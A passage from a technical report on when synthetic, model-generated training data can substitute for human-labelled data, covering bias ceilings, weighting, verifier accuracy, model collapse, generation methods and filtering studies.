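The study of cybersecurity tweets allows a rough test. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 92.3 on that task, so we can assume that 8% of its labels were wrong. If the errors had been random, its 11,451 labels would have been as useful as about 8,100 clean ones, and students trained on them should have beaten students trained on 1,497 expert labels. But they scored one to two points lower, which suggests that Llama made many of the same errors repeatedly.

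The limits are stricter when the texts can be wrong as well as the labels. Suppose that 1,000 correct training examples include 50 of a rare kind, and an adversary adds 50 more of that kind with the wrong label. Fewer than 5% of the examples are now wrong, but the student has 50 examples of the rare kind with each label and cannot tell which label is right. Diochnos proves the general result that no method can guarantee an error rate below ε if an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. A generator that produces many wrong examples of a rare category could do similar damage, even though it is not an adversary.

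### A source that is always slightly off

Synthetic texts can also differ from real ones in a consistent direction. In a made-up example, researchers want to estimate an average. They have 200 human examples, with a variance of 1 around the true average, and 20,000 synthetic examples, with the same variance around a value 0.1 too high. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance.

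| Data used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 200 human examples | 0.0050 |
| 20,000 synthetic examples | 0.01005 |
| Both, with every example counted equally | 0.0099 |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.0033 |

The synthetic estimate has an error of 0.1² + 1/20,000. More synthetic examples shrink only the second part, so the error never falls below 0.01. An estimate from 100 human examples has the same error, 1/100, so the synthetic data can never be worth more than 100 human examples. If b is the bias, m synthetic examples are worth 1/(b² + 1/m) human ones:

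| Synthetic examples | Worth in human examples |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 20,000 | 99.5 |
| Unlimited | 100 |

Halving the bias would raise the ceiling from 100 to 400, which no increase in volume could do.

Pecher and colleagues' results have this shape, with the gains from synthetic data levelling off after about 100 examples. The example above also shows why exchange rates can become very large. For someone who has 1,000 synthetic examples, adding five human ones helps as much as adding about 1,340 synthetic ones. Adding ten human examples takes the total past the ceiling, so no number of synthetic examples could match them.

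The ceiling can be very low in practice. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared opinion survey answers from six language models with answers from people. A sample of two people gave a more accurate average than the models more than 60% of the time, which suggests a ceiling of a few people on many questions. The bias could be much smaller on a classification task, though.

### Weighting the two sources

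In this illustration, counting every example equally wastes the human data, because the synthetic examples make up 99% of the total. The best estimate gives the human average 67% of the weight and the synthetic average 33%, so each human example counts about 200 times as much as each synthetic one. The result is as accurate as an estimate from about 300 human examples alone.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, extend this reasoning to training models. They minimise a weighted sum of the average loss on real data and the average loss on cheaper "surrogate" data, which gets a weight a between 0 and 1. They propose this formula for the resulting error, measured above the lowest error possible:

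error ≈ a²S∞ + [a²(S − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − a)²H^(1/β)]^β

Here H is the error after training on the real data alone, S is the error after training on the surrogate data alone, and S∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited surrogate data. The constant β describes how fast errors fall as the amount of data grows. With β = 1, the formula gives the 0.0033 in the illustration. A team can estimate the other quantities by training separately on a few subsets of different sizes from each dataset, and then predict which mixture will work best.

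Jain and colleagues found support for the formula in four statistical settings, including linear regression with many variables. They also tested it on real data, including in an experiment that trained models to judge the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate. Models trained with good weights beat models trained on either source alone. Equal weighting could make results worse as the surrogate set grew. None of the surrogate datasets came from a language model, so the experiments don't show how well the formula predicts results with synthetic text.

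In one set of simulations, surrogate data lowered the error even when its underlying pattern was unrelated to the real one, because it kept the model from fitting chance patterns in a small real dataset too closely. An improvement after adding synthetic examples therefore doesn't prove that they contained information about the task.

Good weights depend on the bias, which researchers can measure only with human data. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives an example in which the bias is the same, 0.1, but the human estimate has half the variance. The best weight for the synthetic estimate then falls to about 0.20. Jain and colleagues choose the weight by testing several values on real examples held back from training.

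Adding synthetic data to human-labelled data can give a useful but limited gain if the two are weighted correctly. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) combined them to estimate statistical relationships in texts, such as how politeness relates to hedging words. In the best cases, adding synthetic data helped as much as increasing the number of human annotations by more than 50%. Estimates from synthetic data alone were badly biased.

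The amount of synthetic data matters more when all examples are weighted equally. In the illustration, adding 67 synthetic examples to the 200 human ones lowers the error from 0.0050 to 0.0044. With 200 synthetic examples the error is back at 0.0050, and with more it is higher than with none.

*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar U-shaped curve for a broader class of models. The researchers tested it by training a model to find signs of multiple sclerosis in brain scans, using 100 real scans and varying amounts of synthetic data. The model did best with about twice as much synthetic data as real. Their formula predicted a ratio of 1.96, but after they rescaled the images it predicted 0.12. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that a best ratio exists than that the formula can predict it.

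The mixtures in *Human or Synthetic?* did worse than the better source alone, which fits the warning about equal weights. But some did worse than both sources. The illustration cannot explain that, because a weighted average of two estimates never has a larger expected squared error than the worse of the two.

### Why a few human examples can matter so much

Ashok and May's replacement experiments are a harder test of the theory. The table shows the illustration for a training set of 5,000 examples, with the same bias of 0.1.

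| Human examples | Synthetic examples | Error, equal weights | Error, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| 125 | 4,875 | 0.0097 | 0.0045 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0102 |

With equal weights, most of the damage occurs before the data is 90% synthetic, and the last 125 human examples make little difference. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression. In general, adding more data cannot remove an error proportional to the square of the synthetic share.

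Ashok and May found the opposite pattern, with little loss up to 90% and a steep drop in the last 10%. Their results resemble the column for the best weights, although their mixtures gave human examples no extra weight. A language model evidently does not average its training examples.

One possible explanation is that the synthetic data may contain nothing about some of the things a student model needs to learn, such as an abbreviation that no generated note uses. The student can then learn the abbreviation from a few human examples, because no synthetic examples contradict them. In the illustration, by contrast, every synthetic example pulls the estimate away from the truth. This explanation would also fit Ashok and May's finding that the steep drop disappeared when the test texts came from a different dataset, where such details would matter less.

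Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, analyse such gaps. They assume that the synthetic labels follow the same rules as the real ones, so that only the inputs differ. If no real case is missing or too rare in the generator's output, a student trained on synthetic data improves at much the same rate as one trained on real data. But if the generator misses some real cases entirely, a sufficiently flexible student can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and wrong on almost all the missing cases, however much synthetic data it is trained on.

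They demonstrated the worst case with pictures of bears and big cats. A classifier they deliberately trained on real pictures with reversed labels had an error rate of 99.25% on real pictures but at most 0.5% on synthetic ones. Ordinary training on synthetic pictures alone worked much better. Among 90 network designs trained this way, those with lower error rates on synthetic pictures generally had lower error rates on real ones too.

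In the parole study, the encoder models matched the Llama student on synthetic excerpts but failed on real notes, although no one had reversed any labels. Something close to the failure described in the theory can therefore happen in ordinary training. The theory cannot predict which student will fail, because that depends on how each model generalizes to texts unlike those in its training set.

### How accurate a verifier must be

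Selecting examples is another way to reduce errors. A verifier is anything that decides which examples to keep, such as a person, a software test or a judge model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how accurate it has to be. Let p be the share of the generator's labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct example, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Selection works if

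p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

which is the same as pψ < (1 − p)φ. In other words, correct examples must outnumber wrong ones after selection. Suppose a generator is wrong 60% of the time, and the verifier keeps 80% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 examples, it keeps 320 correct and 180 wrong, so the condition holds. Without selection, ψ equals φ and the generator must be right more than half the time.

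In the theorem, a student that meets the condition becomes perfectly accurate, and one that misses it gets every label wrong. This all-or-nothing result depends on unlimited data, two equally common categories, a simple linear student and real inputs with machine labels. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, point out that the theorem also treats wrong labels as random noise. If a generator instead always mislabels notes about secondhand smoke, a verifier that catches every error will remove all of those notes, and the student will have none to learn from.

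Feng and colleagues tested the condition on a task with exact answers, calculating the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. Their generator got within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of problems. It often produced a good answer but failed to select it. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was within 1% on 60.4% of problems, but its own ranking picked such an answer on only 19.2%.

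A student trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Students began to beat the generator when the threshold 1/(1 + ψ/φ) reached about 0.65, which the paper calls close to the generator's error rate. But a generator with 20.2% accuracy has an error rate of about 80%, so selection helped at a lower threshold than the condition predicts. Wrong numerical answers can be near misses and can differ from one another, whereas a question with two categories has only one wrong answer.

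The researchers also used Llama 2 to generate news summaries. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 2 itself improved the student model, while selecting with Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, did about as well as choosing at random. A stronger model is therefore not always a better verifier. The best selection method compared each generated summary with a human one, so a project without human summaries could not use it.

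### One round of training and model collapse

Model collapse usually refers to the decline that can follow when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, but most of the experiments in this report train a student once, on the output of a different and usually stronger model. Researchers have not settled on one definition, and Feng and colleagues use the term even for a single round of training that leaves the student worse than the generator.

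Errors accumulate when estimation and generation are repeated. Suppose researchers estimate an average from 200 human examples, generate 200 new examples around that estimate, re-estimate the average from those alone, and so on. The first estimate has an expected squared error of 0.005, and each further round adds another 0.005, so after ten rounds the error is 0.055, eleven times the original, even though the generator adds no consistent bias. If each round uses twice as many examples as the last, the total error stays below 0.01.

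Fresh human data in every round also prevents the build-up. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when each round has equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With 200 new examples of each kind per round, the error in the illustration then settles at about 0.0031. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies regression models with more parameters than examples and finds that real data should always get at least half the weight.

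A verifier can also prevent collapse, but the model then inherits the verifier's biases. Yi and colleagues analysed linear regression with a verifier that rejects examples far from its own predictions. A single round of filtering and retraining improves the model if the filtering reduces random error by more than it adds bias. Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's estimates, whether or not they are correct. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model can therefore improve at first and later get worse.

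They saw similar behaviour in a small image generator that started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of selection and retraining, it scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 pictures, so much of the improvement came from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures stopped helping earlier or made the generator worse.

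## Trials of better generation: written reasoning, source documents and stronger generators

Generating more synthetic examples does not correct a consistent difference between them and real ones. Researchers have therefore tried to change how generators write, using more varied prompts, written reasoning, source documents and stronger models. Few of these trials included a student trained on human-labelled data for comparison, and none of those in law and telecommunications did. Without that comparison, a trial can show that a method improved a student, but not that it matched human data.

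### Prompts that vary topic and style

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest change in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, and their trial did include a human-labelled baseline. A plain prompt names a category and asks for a text, such as a news article about the federal budget. GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to answer such prompts with articles about the United States. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues estimated that 68% of its articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa.

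Their method, AttrPrompt, adds randomly chosen requirements to each prompt. A prompt about the federal budget might ask for a short piece of investigative journalism on defence spending in Asia. GPT-3.5 suggested the options and people picked the best. Some suggested subtopics fitted more than one category. The effect of tariffs on manufacturers, for example, could belong under "economy" or "international business". Removing these overlaps raised the student's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points.

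The student was BERT, and the training sets for each task were the same size. The table shows accuracy on real test texts.

| Task | Categories | Human-labelled | Plain prompts | Varied prompts | GPT-3.5 prompted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 26 | 83.8 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 23 | 82.2 | 57.3 | 66.1 | 59.6 |
| Reddit posts | 45 | 84.2 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
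| Stack Exchange questions | 50 | 67.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 44.7 |

Varied prompts nearly closed the gap on news articles, but left gaps of 16 to 21 points on the other tasks. News follows a fairly standard style that GPT-3.5 could probably reproduce well, while reviews and forum posts are less uniform.

The gain on news probably came from content more than wording. The varied articles contained 21,400 different words, hardly more than the 20,600 in the plain ones and far fewer than the 70,800 in the real ones. The varied set did not match the real mix of places either. Most of the real articles were also about North America, while the varied ones covered the continents fairly evenly.

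Yu and colleagues also had the language model write extra guidance for the plain prompts. The guidance raised accuracy by four points on news but changed it by two points or less elsewhere. Longer instructions seem to help less than varying the request from prompt to prompt.

Adding the varied synthetic texts to the human-labelled ones raised accuracy by 1.7 to 9.3 points. But the combined sets were twice as large, so some of this gain may come from longer training, as it did in the patent study.

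### Two uses of written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting can improve training data in two ways. A model may choose a more accurate label after reasoning, even if researchers then discard the reasoning. Researchers can also keep the reasoning in the training example so that the student model learns from it.

Take a hospital note that reads "Quit smoking four months ago." Under the smoking guidelines, a past smoker must have stopped at least a year ago, so this patient counts as a current smoker. The same note gives two different training examples:

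| Form | The student reads | The student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | "Quit smoking four months ago." | "Current smoker" |
| Reasoning kept | "Quit smoking four months ago." | "The patient stopped four months ago. A past smoker must have stopped at least a year ago. Current smoker" |

If the researchers discard the reasoning, it helps only when it changes the label. A generator that would have output "current smoker" without the reasoning produces the same example with it. If the researchers keep the reasoning, the student is also trained on the one-year rule, which it would otherwise have to learn from many labelled notes.

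The evidence that reasoning improves labels is weak. In Tseng and colleagues' study of expert labelling, asking standard models to reason step by step slightly lowered their accuracy, and reasoning models brought few statistically significant gains.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, made an early case for keeping the reasoning. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, explained the answer to each training question. The students were T5 models, which can write text. A word at the start of each input told the student whether to give the label or the explanation, and training reduced the sum of two losses:

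loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

Here λ controls how much the explanations count. After training, users ask only for the label, so the student does not have to write an explanation. An encoder model cannot learn this way because it does not write text.

The researchers first trained all the students on human labels and gave some of them PaLM's explanations as well. With explanations, a T5 model with 220 million parameters beat the same model trained on every human label without them, using only 12.5% of the data on e-SNLI and 25% on ANLI (which both test whether one sentence follows from another), 75% on common-sense questions, and 80% on arithmetic problems. Explanations also helped students trained on PaLM's own labels. The comparison with human data therefore shows that machine-written reasoning can reduce the number of human labels a project needs, but it does not test whether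 machine labels with reasoning can replace them.

### Reasoning and self-inspection in AQuilt

In *AQuilt*, Ke, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a cheap generator that writes training examples with reasoning for specialised subjects. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, first wrote questions, reasoning and answers based on passages. For some existing labelled datasets, it added only the reasoning. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting 703,000 examples to generate similar ones. They also trained it to score its own examples from 1 to 5, and usually discarded those scoring 2 or less.

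The small generator then wrote 20,000 examples for each of five tasks: answering questions about passages, answering yes-or-no questions about medical research, taking Chinese school exams, translating legal texts and writing answers to legal essay questions. The table shows the average scores of two students and the average cost per task, which includes training the student.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Cost | Qwen2.5-7B | Cost |
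|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | $0 | 39.7 | $0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, most elaborate method | 46.0 | $14.62 | 51.5 | $13.91 |
| AQuilt | 46.7 | $2.78 | 51.5 | $2.16 |

AQuilt matched DeepSeek-V3 at about 17% of the cost, but that figure does not appear to include building the generator. At the study's prices, the 703,000 DeepSeek-V3 examples used to train the generator might cost about $200. AQuilt saves roughly $12 per task, so it would take about 17 tasks to recover that amount, and more to recover the cost of the training itself.

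Much of the average gain came from the passage questions, where Llama's score rose from 3.7 to 40.9. For this task, the generator wrote questions about the same passages the test used, because the aim was to see how well a student could absorb a known set of documents. Llama's score on the medical questions rose only from 73.6 to 75.2. Ke and colleagues did not train any student on human-labelled data for these tasks.

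They also removed parts of the method to see how much each one mattered to the Llama student:

| Version | Passage questions | School exams | Legal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.7 | 58.3 | 27.8 |
| Full AQuilt | 40.9 | 63.2 | 34.5 |
| Without reasoning | 40.7 | 59.6 | 33.6 |
| Without self-inspection | 40.0 | 61.0 | 34.2 |

Reasoning accounted for 3.5 of the 4.8 points gained on the exams but almost none of the gain on passage questions, where the student mostly has to recall the right words. The researchers removed the reasoning from both the generator's training and the students' examples, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning made the answers more accurate or taught the student something extra.

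### When extra reasoning or effort changed little

*It's All Training* (2026) provides the clearest test of keeping written reasoning in synthetic training data. The paper presents a large set of synthetic texts based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model on these texts twice, once with the reasoning and once without, keeping the amount of training the same. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 42.2% with reasoning and 41.8% without. On questions requiring a written answer, it was 24.3% with reasoning and 22.0% without.

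Most of that difference came from two tests. Without reasoning, scores fell by 10 points on nuclear engineering questions and by 9 on a test of common misconceptions, while recall of facts hardly changed. Like AQuilt's results, this suggests that reasoning helps little with recalling facts. But AQuilt's largest gain from reasoning was on multiple-choice exams, so the format of the questions does not explain when reasoning helps.

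A more elaborate way of generating data may also bring little benefit. In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that extracted concepts, relationships and chains of reasoning from textbook-quality documents in 16 subjects, then used them to write both training examples and a multiple-choice test. After each student took the test, the system wrote new examples to address that student's mistakes.

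The Qwen2.5-7B student scored 65.9 after training on the first 160,000 examples. A much simpler method, which prompts a language model for new examples without using the documents, reached 68.1 with 2,000 examples per subject. The elaborate system moved ahead only after it began correcting the student's mistakes, scoring 68.7 at the smallest scale tested and 70.8 with the full set. That lead is uncertain, because the system used the student's errors on the test to write new training examples, and Pan and colleagues then measured the improvement on the same test. They compared their students with commercial chat models and other synthetic methods, but not with students trained on human-labelled examples from the same subjects.

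### Writing questions from source documents

A generator that works from memory can invent facts. Giving it a source document reduces that risk, because the generator only has to understand the document. The usual method has four steps, shown here with an example that Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, give from German law:

1. **Choose a passage.** Section 857 of the German Civil Code states that possession passes to the heir.
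2. **Write a question.** A man who is his late brother's only heir asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can have his brother's belongings.
3. **Answer from the passage.** Under section 857, the heir already has legal possession and does not need to wait.
4. **Check the answer.** A language model receives the passage, question and answer, and rejects the pair if the passage does not support the answer.

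Errors can enter at any step. The generator may write a question that makes sense only with the passage, such as "What does the text recommend?" A student model that will later work without the passage learns little from such questions. Ke and colleagues found that 8% of DeepSeek-V3's questions for the school exams depended heavily on the passage, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid this. AQuilt's rate was 5%.

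The check can also miss an answer that goes beyond its source. Section 857 does not mention court proceedings, so the advice not to wait is an inference from the passage. A lawyer would have to judge whether that advice holds in practice.

### German statutes and law exams

Bashir and colleagues used this method to train Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to answer questions about German law. They compared two ways of writing the training data. In the simple version, GPT-4 received a passage and wrote a few questions and answers, with no check afterwards. The more detailed version asked for four levels of difficulty:

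- what a section of the law means
- a client's question that does not name the section
- a short scenario in which the section applies
- a scenario that requires several sections

A reviewing model then removed pairs that were unanswerable, unsupported or repetitive, keeping 23,905 of 31,777.

The researchers tested the students on sections of the Civil Code left out of the training data, and on legal documents from the web, such as court decisions. GPT-4.1 judged the written answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

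| Model and training data | Civil Code, written | Civil Code, multiple choice | Web documents, written | Web documents, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 39.2 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama, simple | 37.6 | 64.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama, four levels | 59.2 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Gemma, none | 36.8 | 67.0 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, simple | 46.6 | 67.1 | 41.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemma, four levels | 76.4 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
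| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 72.0 |

The simple data made Llama worse on three of the four tests, so using an authoritative source was not enough. The four-level data improved its results on all four, but the researchers checked only that set, so the study does not show whether the improvement came from the varied questions or the checking.

The students may also have learned more about how to answer questions than about the law. Gemma gained almost 40 points on written Civil Code questions but only eight on multiple-choice ones. The training data did not include the tested sections, so Gemma cannot have memorised them from it. The training answers were precise and cited a section of the law, and GPT-4.1 may have given higher marks to answers in that style.

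The researchers did not train a student on human-labelled data. GerLayQA, a collection of questions from members of the public with expert answers about the Civil Code, was a possible source, but they did not train on it because it came from a web forum and its licensing was unclear. A student trained on it could have shown how the statute-based questions compare with those clients ask.

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, tried to generate law exam questions without source documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, first drew up a tree of topics and subtopics. It then wrote questions for different parts of the tree, made some more complex and checked its own answers. The student model was Gemma 3 4B.

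The full method produced the best student in almost every test, including those on cybersecurity and school mathematics, though it needed up to five times as many model calls per example as a simpler version. But on LEXam, a set of questions from Swiss, EU and international law exams, Gemini was right only 57% of the time, and its checks rejected 61% of the examples. When the researchers divided the remaining examples by complexity, adding more of them improved the student only when they were less complex, probably because Gemini got too many of the complex answers wrong. In school mathematics, by contrast, students trained on the more complex examples scored 10 points higher in accuracy than those trained on the less complex ones. None of these students trained on human-labelled questions.

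### Telecommunications

Engineers who repair mobile networks work from alarm lists, performance counters and long technical standards. Few people can write expert answers about these, so researchers have tried to generate such answers from the documents.

In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Ericsson, a network equipment maker. A search tool found relevant passages for each of 41 topics related to power failures. Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction training, then wrote questions and answers, and the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B rewrote them using the passages. Finally, Qwen3-8B scored the results on criteria such as whether the passages supported the answer and contained its technical terms.

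The researchers compared this combination with each model working alone:

| Generator | Pairs written | Pairs that passed | Average similarity between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 386 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 394 | 303 | 0.65 |
| Both | 813 | 273 | 0.47 |

The base model wrote the most varied questions, but almost none of its pairs passed the checks. With half as many attempts, Qwen3-8B alone produced more usable pairs than the combined method, but its questions were less varied. The combined method therefore suits projects where variety is worth discarding two-thirds of the output.

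The study did not train a student model on either synthetic or human-labelled data, so it shows that the pairs scored well but not that a model would learn from them. Qwen3-8B also scored answers that it had written or rewritten itself, which may have made the checks too lenient. Experts checked and corrected 50 example answers for the prompts. The researchers turned off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning to save time and did not compare the results with reasoning turned on, so the study is not evidence that less reasoning gives better labels, despite the paper's title.

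*It's All Training* does report results for a student. The researchers started with technical standards for mobile networks and Wikipedia articles about telecommunications, about 93 million tokens in total. From these they generated about 460 million tokens of questions, answers and other training text, and trained their 600-million-parameter model further on it. The model's accuracy on TeleQnA, a test of telecommunications knowledge, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Its score for factual accuracy when describing material from the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%.

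Claude Opus 4.5 also graded the answers to 50 telecommunications questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 27.8, a version trained only on material from Wikipedia scored 58.7, and the version that also used the standards scored 67.8. About three-quarters of the gain came from the Wikipedia material, although Wikipedia supplied only about 3% of the source text. Some of that gain may reflect learning the expected kind of answer, and the test was small, with only 50 questions.

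All of these results compare a model with its own earlier version or with a model trained on another synthetic set. The 15-point gain on TeleQnA is an improvement over a small general model. Because the researchers trained no student on answers written by telecommunications experts, the gain does not show how close the synthetic data came to expert data.

### Do stronger generators write better data?

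Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, introduced AgoraBench to compare generators under the same conditions. Six models each wrote 10,000 examples in nine settings. The settings covered mathematics, coding and following instructions, and the generators had to write new problems, answer existing ones or improve existing examples. The student was always the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared its progress with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that Meta trained to follow instructions:

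gap recovered = (student − base model) / (Meta's version − base model) × 100%

If the base model scores 40, Meta's version scores 60 and the student scores 50, the synthetic data has recovered 50% of the gap.

| Generator | Price per million output tokens | Own problem-solving score | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $10.00 | 80.9 | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15.00 | 80.5 | 23.6% |
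| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | 75.4 | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $1.79 | 75.0 | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.40 | 69.6 | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.055 | 50.2 | 15.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B wrote more useful data than the 405B version, at about a thirtieth of the price. It also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing new coding problems, recovering 56% of the gap compared with Claude's 23%. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's problem-solving ability does not strongly predict how useful its data will be. But the two columns in the table have a correlation of about 0.5, and with only six generators, a real relationship of that size could easily miss statistical significance.

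No generator closed the gap in any setting. GPT-4o's new coding problems came closest, closing 74% of it. Meta's version is the closest this benchmark has to a human-data baseline, but it was reportedly trained on more than 10 million human-curated examples, about a thousand times as many as each synthetic set. The benchmark therefore ranks generators but cannot show whether synthetic examples match the same number of human ones. *RoSE* (2025) adds that AgoraBench focuses on students that write text, so its ranking may not apply to encoder classifiers.

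Two studies suggest that a stronger generator helps most when the answers are hard to work out. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a student model learned to write proofs that computer programs behave correctly. It solved 39% of test problems after training on work by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 15% after training on work by the smaller o4-mini. In *ChartVerse* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about charts, 100,000 examples from a generator with 235 billion parameters were more useful than 600,000 from one with 30 billion.

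The generator's own accuracy may also limit the student. In one of the cybersecurity tests by Davidson and colleagues, the student's accuracy rose from 40% to about 65% and then levelled off, a little below Gemini's 70%. In school mathematics, where Gemini scored 88%, the student was still improving at 75%.

A generator's strength matters less when it mainly rewrites text that already contains the information. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that the benefit of rephrased documents eventually stopped growing as the generator became more capable. A small specialised generator can also beat a larger general one. The 7-billion-parameter AQuilt generator gave better average results than Qwen2.5-72B on three tasks (46.2 to 38.4), but most of the difference came from the passage questions, which AQuilt had learned to write partly from existing labelled datasets.

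A strong generator may still need a good prompt. Yu and colleagues found that, with varied prompts, larger OpenAI models generally produced more useful data than smaller ones. But with plain prompts, GPT-3.5's data was less useful on average than data from text-curie-001, an older and weaker model.

*Ask to Distill* (2026) went further and trained the generator to write questions that helped a particular student. The generator was either the student model itself or a stronger model. Before this training, the stronger model's questions worked better on two of three coding tests. Training improved both generators, and the stronger one no longer had a consistent advantage.

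## Trials of filtering, relabelling and reweighting

Better prompts and stronger generators reduce the number of faulty examples but do not eliminate them. Researchers can delete the remaining faulty examples, correct their labels, or give them less weight in training. All three methods require a way to tell good examples from bad ones.

### Ways to check an example

Removing duplicates is the simplest repair. A program compares the examples with one another, so it can find repetition but not a wrong label.

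Researchers often use a second opinion to find wrong labels. A judge model can score each example, and the researchers keep those above a threshold. Alternatively, a second model can label the text without seeing the first label, and the researchers keep the example if the two labels match, as in the parole study.

Round-trip consistency applies the same idea to questions and answers. Suppose a generator chooses the phrase "four months ago" from a patient's note and writes the question "When did the patient quit smoking?" Another model receives the note and the question, but not the answer. If it also answers "four months ago", the researchers keep the pair. This removes questions that don't fit their answers, but it also removes good questions that the second model can't answer correctly.

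If the answer is a program, a formula or a database query, a computer can run it and compare the result with a known one. This check does not use a model to score the answer, although a wrong formula can still give the right result by chance.

Most filters work on finished examples. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) describes a system that checks problems and solutions while the model is still writing them and abandons flawed ones early, which saves computation.

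Relabelling changes only a text's labels. In the Colombian study, for example, researchers added the missing labels to the synthetic psychiatric notes.

### How much a judge can help

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 examples and 20% have wrong labels. A judge model removes 70% of the wrong examples and 10% of the right ones. That leaves 600 wrong examples and 7,200 right ones, so 7.7% of the remaining 7,800 are wrong.

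Now suppose the judge tends to miss the same errors as the generator and catches only 20% of the wrong examples. The last column below estimates how many clean examples each set is equivalent to, using the formula for random label errors, n × (1 − 2r)².

| Filter | Examples kept | Share wrong | Worth in clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Judge that catches 70% of errors | 7,800 | 7.7% | 5,580 |
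| Judge that catches 20% of errors | 8,800 | 18.2% | 3,560 |

The second judge makes the data slightly less useful because the good examples it discards outweigh the errors it finds. Even 3,560 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that errors are random, and errors that both models make are likely to repeat. All three sets easily meet the condition that Feng and colleagues derived for a verifier, so meeting it doesn't show that a filter was worth using.

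A good judge also helps less when the data is already clean. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, filtering with the first judge leaves 8,700 examples, 1.7% of them mislabelled. These are about as useful as 8,110 clean examples, compared with 8,100 for the unfiltered set.

In *CuratorKIT* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on text from three generators, with and without two filters, and scored the resulting models with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Filtering raised the score by 3.1% when the generator had 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 0.5% when it had 4 or 8 billion. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest, without any filter, raised the score about three times as much as filtering the smallest generator's text did.

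In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), small classifiers that use the internal signals of Qwen3-1.7B selected training data about as well as DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Both generally did better than random selection. As the researchers added lower-rated examples, the student model's score rose, fell and then rose again, so the best cut-off may be hard to find without trying several.

### SunGen: learning weights without human labels

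*Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2022) introduced SunGen, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each synthetic example, whereas a filter only keeps or discards it. The examples came from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that often wrote texts that did not fit the requested label. Student models trained on its film reviews became less accurate on real reviews after a few passes through the data, apparently because they had begun to memorise the errors.

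SunGen finds the weights in five steps:

1. Give every synthetic training example a weight of 0.5.
2. Train the student on the weighted examples. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure the student's loss on a second set of synthetic examples. This begins the outer loop.
4. Calculate how changing each weight would change that loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
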